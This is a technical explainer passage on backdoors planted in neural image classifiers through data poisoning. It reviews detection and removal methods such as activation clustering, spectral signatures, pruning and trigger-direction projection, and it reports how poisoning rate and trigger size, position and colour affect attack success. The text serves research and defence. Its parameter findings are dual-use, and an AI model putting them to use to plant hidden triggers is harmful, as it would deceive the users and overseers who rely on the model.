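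Whether a backdoor occupies one neuron or many also depends on what counts as a neuron. A filter in a convolutional layer produces an activation at every position, so it could be counted as one neuron or many, and Gu and colleagues describe groups of neurons without giving their sizes. Looking at a whole layer at once is therefore safer. The methods below treat all the activations of a layer as a vector, or list of numbers, and compare the vectors of marked and unmarked images without assuming that any particular neuron is responsible.

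### Activation clustering

After poisoning, the images with a given label come from two sources. In an all-to-all attack on digits, the images labelled 0 are real 0s and 9s marked with the trigger. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reasoned that the network uses different features to classify the two groups, so their activations should differ. Their method has five steps.

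1. Train the network on the suspect data.
2. Run every training image through it and save the activations of the last hidden layer, the one before the logits.
3. Sort the saved vectors by label and treat each label separately.
4. Compress each vector to ten numbers, because distances become less informative when vectors are very long. They used independent component analysis, which describes the data as a mixture of a few statistically independent signals.
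5. Split the compressed vectors into two clusters with k-means. This algorithm places two centres c_1 and c_2, assigns each vector to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until nothing changes.

The last step looks for the two centres that make the total squared distance as small as possible:

total = Σ_i min( ‖a_i − c_1‖², ‖a_i − c_2‖² )

Here a_i is the compressed vector of image i, and ‖…‖ is the length of a vector.

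K-means always returns two clusters, even when all the images are clean. Chen and colleagues therefore needed a way to decide whether the split means anything. One option is to compare the sizes. When 15 per cent of a digit class was poisoned, the clusters contained 85 and 15 per cent of the images. Clean classes split more evenly, with 70 to 30 as the most uneven case. Another option is the silhouette score. For each image, let a be the average distance to the other images in its own cluster and b the average distance to those in the other cluster. The score is then

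s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

averaged over all images. It is close to 1 if the clusters are compact and far apart, and close to 0 if they run into each other. Clean classes scored at most 0.11. Most poisoned ones scored 0.15 or more, but two scored only 0.10 and 0.09, so no threshold separates the groups perfectly.

The most reliable check was to train a new network without the suspected cluster and then use it to classify the images in that cluster. For the poisoned classes 0 to 5, the new network labelled 90 to 98 per cent of these images with their true digit and at most 1 per cent with the planted label.

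In the main digit experiment, 10 per cent of each class was poisoned, and clustering the network's activations put 99.97 per cent of the images in the correct group. Clustering the raw pixels put only 58.6 per cent in the correct group, whereas labelling every image clean would have been 90 per cent accurate. Raw pixels also vary with slant, thickness and many other features, so the best split into two groups has little to do with the poison. When a third of each class was poisoned, clustering on raw pixels improved to 90.8 per cent.

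The marked images labelled 0 differ from the others with that label both in carrying the mark and in showing a 9. A network trained only on clean data would also produce very different activations for 9s and 0s, so the 99.97 per cent does not by itself show that the network has a trigger detector. Chen and colleagues attribute the separation partly to the difference in digits. In a plot of the activations, the poisoned images lay close to clean images of the digits they showed.

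Chen and colleagues also merged 7, 8 and 9 into a single class and poisoned it with marked 4s, 5s and 6s. The clustering separated the poisoned images from the clean ones with 99.9 per cent accuracy, rather than separating the 7s from the 8s and 9s. They suggest that training never required the network to distinguish 7s, 8s and 9s, since they shared a label, but did require it to recognise unmarked 4s, 5s and 6s.

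The clustering result therefore reflects the digit more than the mark. The last hidden layer still contains information about which digit the picture shows, even when the backdoor makes the network output the planted label.

To isolate the mark, one would have to compare each marked image with the same image unmarked. If a(x) is a layer's activation vector for picture x, and T is again the operation that stamps the mark, the average of

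a(T(x)) − a(x)

over many pictures gives the trigger direction. Since both versions show the same digit, the difference can come only from the mark. This comparison requires knowledge of the trigger, which Chen and colleagues assumed the user did not have.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for a single direction in which the poisoned images stand out. Suppose that a class has n training images, and let R(x_i) be the activation vector of image x_i in a chosen layer. The method first calculates the average vector of the class:

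R̄ = (1/n) × Σ_i R(x_i)

It then subtracts this average from every vector and finds the direction v, a vector of length 1, along which the results vary most. This is the top singular vector of the centred data. Each image gets an outlier score, which is its squared distance from the average along v:

τ_i = ( (R(x_i) − R̄) · v )²

The method removes the images with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest. It removes 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned images that the user expects. If the user knows that 250 images are poisoned, the method removes 375, of which at least 125 are clean.

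The direction v can reveal the poison because two groups with different averages increase the variation along the line between them. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class and Δ the difference between the average vectors of the clean and the poisoned images. Along the direction of Δ, mixing the groups adds

ε × (1 − ε) × ‖Δ‖²

to the variance. If this is much larger than the variance within each group, v points roughly along Δ. Tran and colleagues prove that the two groups are separable if

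‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε

where σ² is an upper limit on the variance within either group in any direction. Separable means that there is a threshold that fewer than a share ε of the clean images exceed and fewer than a share ε of the poisoned ones fall below.

If ε = 0.1 and σ² = 1, the condition requires ‖Δ‖² to be at least 60, so the averages must be at least about 7.7 apart. At that distance, mixing the groups adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 60 = 5.4 to the variance, compared with at most 1 within each group. The overall average lies a tenth of the way from the clean average to the poisoned one, so if v points exactly along Δ, the centre of the clean group scores 0.6 and the centre of the poisoned group scores 48.6. With ε = 0.01, the averages would have to be at least 24.5 apart, because a smaller group has less influence on v.

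The theorem guarantees a weaker result than these scores show. With ε = 0.1, up to a tenth of the clean images may exceed the threshold. There are nine times as many clean images as poisoned ones, so nearly half of the images above the threshold could be clean.

The measured results were better than this guarantee. Tran and colleagues poisoned CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, with marks shaped like a pixel, an X or an L. In one experiment, they added marked planes to the bird class. The average vector, whose length was about 79, moved by only 6.2. But the top singular value, which measures the variation along v, rose from 1,194 to 1,613, while the second rose only from 1,116 to 1,207. When they added marked cars to the cat class, the top value rose from 1,017 to 1,884.

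The table shows the eight runs in their main results that added 250 poisoned images to the target class. The last column gives the share of marked test images that a network trained only on clean data labels as the target class.

| Attack success before removal | Poisoned images left, of 250 | Attack success after retraining | Clean network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
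| 88.8% | 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 89.8% | 7 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 97.9% to 99.8% (four runs) | 0 | 0.0% to 8.3% | 0.0% to 8.0% |

The method found more of the poison in networks that had learned the backdoor better. One additional run did not fit this pattern, as it had 87.8 per cent attack success and left only one poisoned image. The runs also used different pairs of classes. Still, we would expect this pattern if training on the poison increases the separation. If the separation came only from the difference between classes such as planes and birds, there would be little reason to expect it to rise with the attack success rate.

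Tran and colleagues explain this by noting that the mark alone is enough to predict the label, so training pushes the network to amplify it from layer to layer. They report that the method failed on the raw pixels, where a small mark contributes little to the total variation, but worked in many of the later layers. In the traffic-sign network, the neurons that stood out were also late in the network, in the last convolutional layer.

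The length of the activation vector is sometimes enough to separate marked from unmarked images, as Sarkar and colleagues found in a digit network with a one-pixel trigger. For the colour photographs, however, Tran and colleagues found that the lengths overlapped considerably and that only the direction v separated the groups well. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the same calculation to models trained on program code.

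Clustering and spectral signatures both rely on a separation between the activations of poisoned and clean images, but Guo and colleagues note that these activations sometimes overlap.

### Responding to the trigger and causing the answer

All the evidence so far concerns what changes inside a network when the mark appears, but a neuron can respond strongly to the mark without affecting the label. Suppose neuron A has an activation of 2 on marked images and a weight of 7 to the target logit, while neuron B has an activation of 20 and a weight of 0.1. Both have an activation of 0 on unmarked images. In a plot of activations, B looks ten times as important as A. But A adds 14 to the target logit, enough to overcome another class's lead of 12, while B adds only 2, which is not enough on its own to change the label.

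Filters that start with a positive sum on the mark respond to it before the network has seen any poisoned images. Some may keep responding to it after training, even if no later layer uses their output. A plot of average activations would show both these filters and the ones the backdoor depends on.

Marked and unmarked images may also lie far apart along a direction v in a whole layer's activations, but the logits depend on v only if the next layer's weights use that direction. Testing whether a neuron, filter or direction contributes to the backdoor requires setting it to zero and checking whether marked images still receive the planted label.

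## What happens when the suspected parts are removed or added

Setting neuron B from the last example to zero would leave marked images with the planted label, while setting neuron A to zero would restore the true label. This kind of test can establish a cause because the experimenter changes only one part of the network, whereas adding the mark to an image changes many neurons at once.

Removing a part tests whether it is necessary, meaning that the backdoor fails without it. Adding a part tests whether it is sufficient, meaning that activating it on an unmarked image produces the planted label. Suppose the true class's logit exceeds the target's by 12 before four neurons each add 3.5 to the target logit. Each of the four is necessary, because the other three add only 10.5, but none is sufficient alone. If two neurons each add 14 instead, either is sufficient and neither is necessary. An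 experimenter who removed them one at a time would see no change in the predicted label and might wrongly conclude that neither matters.

Removing a part can also stop the attack even if that part doesn't detect the trigger. Deleting the target logit, for example, reduces attack success to zero, but the classifier needs that logit to recognize genuine images of the target class. Marked 7s would be classified as 7s again, so recovered accuracy would look good too. Clean accuracy would fall by about ten points with ten classes, which would expose the mistake, but by only about one point with 100 classes, so accuracy on genuine images of the target class needs a separate check.

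### Amplifying the trigger neurons

Gu and colleagues tested the three groups of neurons that had stood out in the last convolutional layer of their traffic-sign network. They multiplied the input weights of these neurons by a factor k between 1 and 100. For each value of k, they retrained the fully connected layers from scratch on five classes of unmarked Swedish signs and measured the new network's accuracy.

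| Factor k | Accuracy on unmarked signs | Accuracy on marked signs | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9% | 61.6% | 13.3 |
| 10 | 71.3% | 49.7% | 21.6 |
| 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% | 23.2 |
| 30 | 65.3% | 40.5% | 24.8 |
| 50 | 62.4% | 34.3% | 28.1 |
| 70 | 60.8% | 32.8% | 28.0 |
| 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% | 28.6 |

A Swedish network derived from a clean American one scored 72.7 per cent on unmarked signs and 70.2 per cent on marked ones, a difference of only 2.5 points. Amplifying the suspected neurons more than doubled the drop in accuracy caused by the mark, so they influence the answer.

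The Swedish training data contained no marks and no planted label, but the mark still did damage, probably because the trigger neurons were almost inactive during retraining. Their connections to the next layer would then have received hardly any gradient and kept their random starting values. When a mark appears, the neurons add a random disturbance to the next layer, and this disturbance grows with k. This would also explain why the difference stops growing at about k = 50, since a disturbance that already dominates the answer cannot do much more harm.

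Accuracy on unmarked signs fell by 15.5 points, although Gu and colleagues had expected little change. Perhaps the neurons were never completely inactive on these signs. Scaling a neuron's weights but not its bias can also activate a neuron that was inactive. On a solid white patch, the hand-built filter from the worked example gives a sum of 1, and its bias of −3 keeps it inactive. With weights ten times as large and the same bias, the result is 10 − 3 = 7.

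This experiment did not switch the neurons off or deliberately activate them on unmarked signs, so it does not strictly test whether they are necessary or sufficient. It also did not include a control that multiplied the weights of other neurons in the layer by the same factors.

### Removing neurons that are silent on clean images

Liu and colleagues used pruning, which means deleting neurons from a network, to look for the neurons a backdoor needs. They ran clean images through a backdoored network and recorded the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, counting a whole filter as one neuron. They then deleted these neurons one by one, starting with the least active, and measured clean accuracy and attack success as they went.

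The results fell roughly into three phases. The first neurons deleted were active on neither clean nor marked images, so deleting them changed nothing. The next were active on marked images but not on clean ones, and attack success fell while clean accuracy held. The last were neurons required for the normal task.

In all three networks, attack success dropped sharply at some point after 68 to 82 per cent of the layer's neurons had been removed. When removal stopped once clean accuracy had fallen by more than 4 per cent, attack success fell from 99 per cent to zero in the face network, from 77 to 13 per cent in the spoken-digit network, and from 98 to 35 per cent in the traffic-sign network. A user could apply this stopping rule without knowing the trigger, since it depends only on clean images.

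The experiment shows that the face backdoor needed neurons that contribute little to recognising ordinary faces. The high percentages do not mean that the backdoor occupied most of the layer, because the order of deletion depends on activity on clean images, and many of the deleted neurons were idle on marked images too. The sharp drop also does not mean that a single neuron was responsible. In the example with four neurons that each add 3.5, deleting any one of them disables the backdoor completely.

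Fine-tuning after pruning restored some of the lost clean accuracy and further weakened the remaining backdoors. Attack success fell to 2 per cent for spoken digits and 28.8 per cent for traffic signs, while clean accuracy was at most 0.2 points below the original network's.

Liu and colleagues also showed that a backdoor can share neurons with the normal task instead of using separate ones. Pruning the neurons least active on clean images then damages ordinary classification before it disables the backdoor. Liu and colleagues suggest that neurons could be shared in two ways. First, the strength of a neuron's activation could indicate whether the mark is present. Suppose a neuron's activation is between 0 and 3 on ordinary images and 5 on marked ones. A neuron in the next layer that computes ReLU(a − 4), where a is that activation, then outputs 1 for marked images and 0 for all others. Second,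 the mark could suppress neurons that normally support the true class. In both cases the neurons are active on clean images, so a search for inactive neurons misses them.

### Finding neurons by disturbing them

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, looked for neurons that are easy to push into producing the planted label, whatever their activity on clean images. They changed the weights and bias of every neuron by a small percentage, so that a neuron with weights w, input h and bias b computes

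ReLU( (1 + δ) × w·h + (1 + ξ) × b )

Each neuron has its own δ and ξ, both between −ε and ε. Gradient steps adjust them to maximize the loss on clean images. This is like searching for an adversarial example, except that it changes the network instead of the image.

The hand-built filter shows the effect of such a change. With a bias of −4, it does not activate on the crossing of an 8, because 3.8 − 4 = −0.2. If ε is 0.4, the search can scale up the weights by 40 per cent and shrink the bias by 40 per cent, which gives 1.4 × 3.8 − 0.6 × 4 = 2.92, so the trigger detector now activates on an ordinary 8. It still does not activate on a blank patch, because the inputs there are zero and the larger weights have no effect.

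Wu and Wang applied the search to three CIFAR-10 image classifiers. All three used ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network with 4,810 neurons by their count. One was clean, one had a backdoor triggered by a fixed patch, and one had a backdoor whose trigger differs from image to image. For the same ε, the backdoored networks made more errors than the clean one. They gave most of the misclassified images the target label, although none of the images carried a trigger. The clean network's errors tended towards a different class.

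This result is closer to a test of sufficiency, because changes inside the network produced the planted label without the mark. But the search changed all the neurons at once, so the result does not show which of them produced the label.

To find out, Wu and Wang gave each neuron a mask m between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights, and adjusted the masks to minimise

α × (loss on clean images) + (1 − α) × (largest loss on clean images when δ and ξ vary)

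The first term keeps neurons that the normal task needs. The second lowers the mask of any neuron that can do great harm when disturbed. With α = 0.2, ε = 0.4 and 500 clean images, they adjusted the masks for 2,000 rounds, then deleted every neuron with a mask below 0.2 and left the remaining weights unchanged. The table compares attack success after this procedure with attack success after Liu and colleagues' Fine-Pruning method on the same networks.

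| Trigger | Before | After Fine-Pruning | After Adversarial Neuron Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 99.97% | 5.34% | 0.45% |
| Pattern blended over the whole image | 100% | 65.39% | 0.46% |
| Different for each image, one target | 98.49% | 20.73% | 0.88% |
| Different for each image, all-to-all | 92.88% | 32.36% | 0.86% |
| Patch with correct labels | 99.94% | 3.40% | 3.98% |
| Stripes with correct labels | 94.26% | 0.32% | 0.28% |

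The new procedure lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points on average, and Fine-Pruning lowered it by 2 points. Their attack success rates differed most for the blended pattern. Fine-Pruning deletes neurons only in the last convolutional layer, while the new procedure can delete them in any layer, so this backdoor may depend on neurons in earlier layers. But the two methods also select neurons differently, and the comparison does not separate the effects of these two differences.

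Which neurons are removed matters more than how many. In the network with the blended pattern, the standard search deleted 233 neurons, about 5 per cent of the total. A more intensive search with the same ε deleted 296, yet the attack still succeeded 31 per cent of the time. Wu and Wang explain that with large changes and many search steps, too many neurons look suspicious and the masks no longer isolate those that serve the backdoor.

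They also adjusted the masks without the second term, to find only neurons that the clean task can do without. Deleting slightly more than 5 per cent of the neurons in the resulting order disabled the patch backdoor too, but clean accuracy began to fall markedly. The ranking therefore mixed trigger neurons with neurons the clean task needs.

In their smallest experiment, which is the closest to the digit network in the worked example, they put a backdoor in an MNIST network with two convolutional layers, one fully connected layer and an output layer. Deleting two neurons in the second layer reduced attack success to 0.43 per cent and left clean accuracy at 99.04 per cent. Deleting 150 neurons in the fully connected layer only reduced attack success to 4.42 per cent, and clean accuracy fell to 92.48 per cent. In this network, the effect of the mark apparently passed through very few filters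 before it spread over many neurons. Because the two filters were deleted together, the result does not show whether the backdoor needed both or only one.

### The vision transformer and its trigger direction

If the effect of the mark is spread over many neurons, deleting them one at a time may not reveal it. Suppose that a layer has 100 neurons and the mark raises each activation by 1. This moves the activation vector by a distance of 10 in the direction r, whose 100 entries are all 0.1. Cancelling the change in one neuron reduces the movement along r by only 1%, from 10 to 9.9. Removing the activation vector's component along r removes the entire effect.

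In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026), Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues tested whether backdoors depend on a direction of this kind. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, here 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a vector called a token. It also adds a class token, which does not correspond to any patch. In these models, the tokens then pass through 12 blocks. Each block has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a small fully connected network, which processes each token separately. Both add their output to the token's current vector instead of replacing it. After the last block, the model computes the logits from the class token alone, so a mark in the corner can affect the logits only if attention carries information about it to that token.

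Karayalçin and colleagues calculated the trigger direction r^l of each layer l by averaging the difference in activations between marked and unmarked copies of the same training images. They calculated one version for the class token alone and another for all the tokens together. Both require the trigger, which the researchers had along with the training data. They stress that the method is not intended as a defence.

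They then made three kinds of change. First, they added r^l to the activations of unmarked images in one layer and counted how many received the target label, to test whether r^l is sufficient to produce that label. Second, they subtracted r^l from the activations of marked images and counted how many received their true label. This subtracts the same average shift from every image, even though the mark may have shifted a particular image's activations by more or less.

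The third change, projection, removes the direction from the weights. If r̂ is the direction scaled to length 1 and W is a matrix of weights, the new matrix is

W_new = W − r̂ r̂ᵀ W

After this change, W's output has no component along r̂. For example, let r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and the old output be (5, 10). Its component along r̂ is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11. Subtracting 11 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (−1.6, 1.2), whose component along r̂ is zero. This differs from deleting a neuron, because both entries have changed and neither has become zero. Karayalçin and colleagues made this change to every matrix that adds to the tokens' vectors, from the first layer to the last. They used a single direction for the whole network, taken from the layer where the combined effect of adding and subtracting rose most from the previous layer.

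### Results in 33 models

The models came from a public collection, which reduces the risk that the researchers' training choices shaped the result. They were trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes), with between 1 and 10 per cent of the training images poisoned. The table's averages include only models with at least 90 per cent attack success before any change.

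| Data set | Models | Attack success | Unmarked images given the target label after adding the direction to all tokens | Attack success after projection | Recovered accuracy after projection | Clean accuracy before and after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 97.6% | 96.5% | 0.3% | 84.6% | 95.4%, 93.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 96.9% | 87.5% | 15.9% | 51.4% | 78.6%, 78.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 8 | 99.0% | 99.5% | 1.3% | 56.4% | 70.7%, 70.4% |
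| All | 33 | 97.7% | 93.7% | 6.7% | 64.7% | 82.8%, 82.0% |

Adding the direction to all tokens had almost the same effect as the trigger. Adding it only to the class token was less effective, giving 67.6 per cent of unmarked images the target label. Subtracting it from all tokens restored the true label for 53.8 per cent of marked images, and subtracting it from the class token restored it for 21.3 per cent. Karayalçin and colleagues did not tune the size of these changes, and doing so might have improved the results.

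Projection was more thorough, reducing average attack success from 97.7 to 6.7 per cent while lowering average clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. Recovered accuracy stayed below clean accuracy, at least partly because the triggers distort the image.

The models left out of the averages support this explanation. They include all three CIFAR-100 models with the fixed patch of Gu and colleagues, which had attack success rates of 39.5, 78.7 and 85.8 per cent. Projection reduced the rate to 0.3 per cent or less in each. In the model with 5 per cent poisoning, recovered accuracy was 80.7 per cent, close to its clean accuracy of 81.8 per cent. A small patch hides little of the picture, so the network can classify the rest almost normally once the backdoor is gone.

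Projection clearly failed only against the blended trigger on CIFAR-100, a faint cartoon picture of Hello Kitty laid over the whole image. With 5 per cent poisoning, projection reduced this attack's success rate only from 99.5 to 53.9 per cent, while the rate for every other attack fell below 5 per cent. The blended trigger accounts for most of the 6.7 per cent average success rate that remains after projection. Its effect in these models evidently does not lie along a single direction. The overlay alone cannot be the reason, because projection removed the same kind of backdoor on CIFAR-10.

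Some of the successes are in doubt because projection also sharply reduced recall. The appendix gives precision and recall for each model without defining them. Recall normally means the share of a class's images that the network classifies correctly, and the values fit the number of test images in a single class, presumably the target. In a CIFAR-100 model with a patch trigger and 5 per cent poisoning, projection reduced recall from 90 per cent to zero. For a trigger that slightly warps the image, recall fell from 75 to 14 per cent.

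If these figures do refer to the target class, projection had the same effect on the patch model as deleting the target logit would. The model stopped giving the target label to any image, including genuine images of that class. Its clean accuracy fell only from 83.1 to 81.6 per cent because the class makes up a hundredth of the test set. Marked images end up with the target label, so the trigger direction can include part of what the network uses to recognise the target class. Projection then removes that part along with the trigger signal.

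The CIFAR-10 results are more convincing on this point. A model that could no longer recognise the target class at all would lose about ten points of clean accuracy, but the average loss was 1.5 points. On Tiny ImageNet, with a patch trigger and 10 per cent poisoning, recall for the target class fell from 92 to 88 per cent. In these models, projection could disable the backdoor without destroying the class.

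Karayalçin and colleagues also started with marked images and searched for tiny pixel changes that would stop the network from assigning the target label. On CIFAR-100, 22 to 29 per cent of the images with the blended or warping trigger returned to their true class. In the later layers, the pixel changes moved the class token backwards along the trigger direction, even in many images that ended up in another wrong class. This is consistent with the idea that the direction carries the backdoor. But any image that leaves the target class must also lose the features of that class, so the late layers cannot show whether the pixel changes stopped the network from detecting the trigger or only reversed the effect of detecting it.

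### Patches and distributed triggers

Repeating the additions and subtractions in each layer shows how far a trigger's effect has travelled. With fixed triggers, such as a patch or the Hello Kitty overlay, adding the direction to all tokens already worked in the earliest layers. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the average difference between marked and unmarked images in the first layer is little more than the trigger in another form. Adding it there is almost the same as stamping the trigger on the image.

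The class token is more informative because the image does not enter the network through it. Adding the direction to this token had little effect in the early layers, but the share of images classified as the target label then rose sharply within two or three layers. By those layers, attention has carried information about the trigger from the image patches to the class token.

This happened in earlier layers for triggers that make small changes throughout the image. Karayalçin and colleagues tested three of them: the slight warp, a reduction in the number of colour shades, and a faint pattern that differs from image to image. For the faint pattern, the rise began at about the fifth or sixth of the 12 layers on all three data sets. Their explanation is that each token can show signs of such a trigger on its own. A fixed patch occupies one place, and a fixed overlay looks different in each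 place, so the network has to detect different features at different positions before it can combine them.

Two other kinds of transformer behaved similarly on Tiny ImageNet. Changing the class token worked only in the last few layers with a patch trigger, but already worked in the middle layers with the warp. One of the two models has no class token, so the researchers used the average of all tokens instead.

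They also tried to use this early activity to detect a backdoor from the weights, without images or knowledge of the trigger. In the final layer, each class i has a vector of weights c_i, and moving a token along c_i raises that class's logit. The detector measures how strongly the output weights W of the first few layers point along or against c_i by counting the entries in c_iᵀW whose absolute value exceeds a threshold. This count is the class's score. If the highest score is far above the second highest relative to the spread of the others, the detector flags the highest-scoring class as the likely target.

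The test takes about a minute per model. It easily detected the warp and the reduced colour shades, and the faint pattern was borderline. It did not work at all on patch triggers. This may be because the detector examines only the early layers, while the layer results show that information about a patch reaches the class token later.

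## How the number of poisoned images, the trigger and the network size matter

Researchers have also trained many networks that differ in one respect, such as the share of poisoned images or the size of the mark, and compared how well each learns the backdoor. The worked example suggests that more marked images speed up learning, that a mark producing a larger activation needs smaller weights, and that even a small network has room for a backdoor, because one filter and one connection are enough.

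### The poisoning rate

Gu and colleagues plotted their digit network's error against the share of marked images in training. As the share grew, the error on marked digits fell and the error on unmarked digits rose. *SoK: A Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Trigger Characteristics in Image Classification* (Abad, Xu and colleagues, 2023) lists the shares Gu and colleagues tested as 10, 30 and 50 per cent. The backdoor already worked at 10 per cent, so the plot doesn't cover the lower shares at which the backdoor would begin to fail.

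Li and colleagues tried lower poisoning rates on CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional network, WideResNet-16-1. Four of their six attacks reached almost 100 per cent success at a rate of 0.5 per cent, or 250 of the 50,000 images. The table shows their results at 1 and 10 per cent, which they report without a measure of spread.

| Trigger | Labels | Attack success at 1% | Attack success at 10% | Clean accuracy at 1% | Clean accuracy at 10% |
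|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | false | 99.5% | 100% | 85.6% | 85.4% |
| Reversed watermark | false | 97.1% | 100% | 83.5% | 82.1% |
| Random pixels blended over the image | false | 99.5% | 100% | 83.3% | 84.5% |
| Different for each image | false | 99.9% | 100% | 82.2% | 83.9% |
| Sine wave | correct | 62.1% | 99.5% | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| Patch on altered images | correct | 54.4% | 99.8% | 83.8% | 83.4% |

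Poisoning ten times as many images made a large difference with correct labels but hardly any with false labels, because the false-label backdoor already worked almost every time at 1 per cent. The poisoning rates in the last two rows may not be comparable with the others. Ten per cent of CIFAR-10 would be every image in the target class, so these rates may be percentages of that class rather than of the whole training set.

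A network trained on clean data scored 89.1 per cent, several points above all the poisoned ones. The poisoned networks' accuracy on clean images was about the same at both poisoning rates, although a tenth of the poison should have done less damage if poison had caused the gap. Li and colleagues trained the attacked networks without data augmentation, the random cropping and mirroring of training images that usually improves accuracy. If they used it for the clean network, that could explain the gap. At 50 per cent poisoning, however, the accuracy of four attacked networks fell further, to between 66 and 75 per cent.

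Abad and colleagues also found that attack success generally rose as the poisoning rate increased from 0.5 to 2 per cent. Subtle triggers that cover the whole image needed more poisoned images than a patch, which reached 99 per cent success. Over the same range, the highest success rate rose from 50 to 90 per cent with a faint pattern that differs from image to image, and from 12 to 59 per cent with a slight warp.

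*BackdoorBench* covers the widest range of poisoning rates, from 0.1 to 10 per cent. In most cases, the attack's success rose steadily with the poisoning rate if nobody tried to remove the backdoor. After fine-tuning on clean images, however, the attack was often most successful at an intermediate rate. Before fine-tuning, a network trained with 5 per cent poisoning classified 99 per cent of the fine-tuning images correctly, compared with 92 per cent for one trained with 10 per cent poisoning. Images that a network already classifies confidently hardly change its weights during fine-tuning, so the network with less poisoning kept more of its backdoor.

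### Share and number

The data set in these experiments had a fixed size, so the share and the number of marked images rose together. In the worked example, each marked image pushes w up once per pass through the data, so 600 marked images need about 5.4 passes to reach the tie whether they make up 1 per cent of the training set or 0.1 per cent. With weight decay, however, the share also matters, because adding clean images lowers it and can stop w from growing far enough.

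To separate the two, an experiment would have to keep the marked images fixed and vary the number of clean ones, which none of the image studies in this section did. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that adding clean examples to a fixed set of poisoned ones could even enable a language model to learn a backdoor, which we would not expect from the worked example.

Li and colleagues report that some attacks on CIFAR-10 still succeed with only 50 or 100 marked images, which is 0.1 or 0.2 per cent of the data.

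A comparison between data sets weakly suggests that the share of poisoned images matters too. In *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020) used CIFAR-10 and Flowers, a set of 4,242 photographs of five kinds of flower. They replaced 10 per cent of the target class with marked images from other classes, which is 1 per cent of all the images in CIFAR-10 and 1.7 to 2.5 per cent in Flowers, depending on the target. With a black square as the trigger, the attack on a ResNet-50 network reached 74 per cent success on CIFAR-10 with about 300 marked images, and 75 per cent on Flowers with fewer than 100. However, the two sets also differ in resolution and number of classes.

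The choice of images matters even when their share and number are fixed. Truong and colleagues took the marked images either from a single class or from all classes except the target. Across three networks and two data sets, the average success rate was 38 per cent with one source class and 72 per cent with many. They suggest that a network learns the trigger better when the trigger appears on many classes that all receive the same label. This fits the worked example, since a network that sees the mark only on dogs can learn the combination of mark and dog. The test may also have been harder for the networks with one source class, since most classes had never carried the mark in their training and the test may have included marked images from all classes except the target.

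### Size, position and contrast

Abad and colleagues trained more than 10,000 backdoored networks to compare triggers. They used the standard architectures AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152 on MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. The trigger was a square 4, 6 or 8 per cent as wide as the image. They placed it in one of the four corners or the middle, and coloured it black, white or, for the colour photographs, green. They trained each network five times for every combination of these settings and poisoning rate, with 20 passes through the training data each time.

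The square had to be large enough. In one comparison at 1 per cent poisoning, enlarging a black square in the bottom right corner from 6 to 8 per cent raised ResNet's success rate from 40 to more than 90 per cent. In another, GoogLeNet's rate rose from around 10 to more than 80 per cent. A rate of 10 per cent probably means there was no backdoor, because Abad and colleagues appear to include marked images of the target class in their test, and in a set with ten classes these alone would produce about 10 per cent.

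They conclude that the size of the trigger matters more than the poisoning rate. But the two factors interact. With a small square, a higher poisoning rate sometimes raised the success rate a great deal, but with a large square the success rate was already high and more poison added little. The area of the square and the poisoning rate each increased fourfold across the settings tested, and different ranges could change the ranking.

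The training method may also have made the square's size more important. All the networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and Abad and colleagues kept most of the pretrained weights fixed. In three of the four networks, they retrained only the last layer and some layers that rescale activations. Unlike the network in the worked example, whose filter learns together with w, these three could not develop a new filter for the square. They had to detect it with existing features, which a tiny square changes only slightly.

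No trigger position was best on every dataset. With squares below 8 per cent on MNIST and CIFAR-10, all four corners worked about equally well and the middle worked less well. At 8 per cent, position hardly mattered. On Tiny ImageNet, most backdoors failed unless the square was in the middle. Abad and colleagues suggest that this is because objects in Tiny ImageNet are often off-centre. That could explain why the middle worked better than on the other datasets, but not why the corners failed. Cropping the edges of the images during training would produce the same result, although the paper mentions only resizing.

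The effect of colour depends on what the square covers. Black squares had little success in the corners of MNIST images, which are already black. The square changes no pixels there, so the poisoned images are just digits with wrong labels. White squares in the same corners worked. On CIFAR-10, small white squares in the top right corner were more effective than black ones for GoogLeNet. On Tiny ImageNet, an 8 per cent square in a corner usually had a success rate near zero, but a green one reached up to 40 per cent.

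Truong and colleagues varied contrast more directly by changing the transparency of two triggers that cover the whole image. In 432 training runs, less transparent triggers were sometimes much more effective. This fits the worked example, in which a pattern at half brightness gives half the sum.

### Moving the trigger after training

If the mark always sits in the same place during training, the network may learn to respond to its shape anywhere in the picture, or only in that place. Researchers can test this by moving the mark in the test images. If the backdoor still works, the network does not need the mark to be in its original position. If the backdoor fails, the position matters, but the network may respond to any bright patch there, whatever its shape. Researchers can check for that by putting a different shape in the original position.

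*BackdoorBench* moved a patch between the four corners and the middle of the image, using ResNet-18 and VGG-19. On CIFAR-10, a backdoor trained with the patch in the top left corner also responded to it in the top right corner, but not in either bottom corner. This pattern did not appear on CIFAR-100. The backdoor generally tolerated changes to the trigger better at higher poisoning rates.

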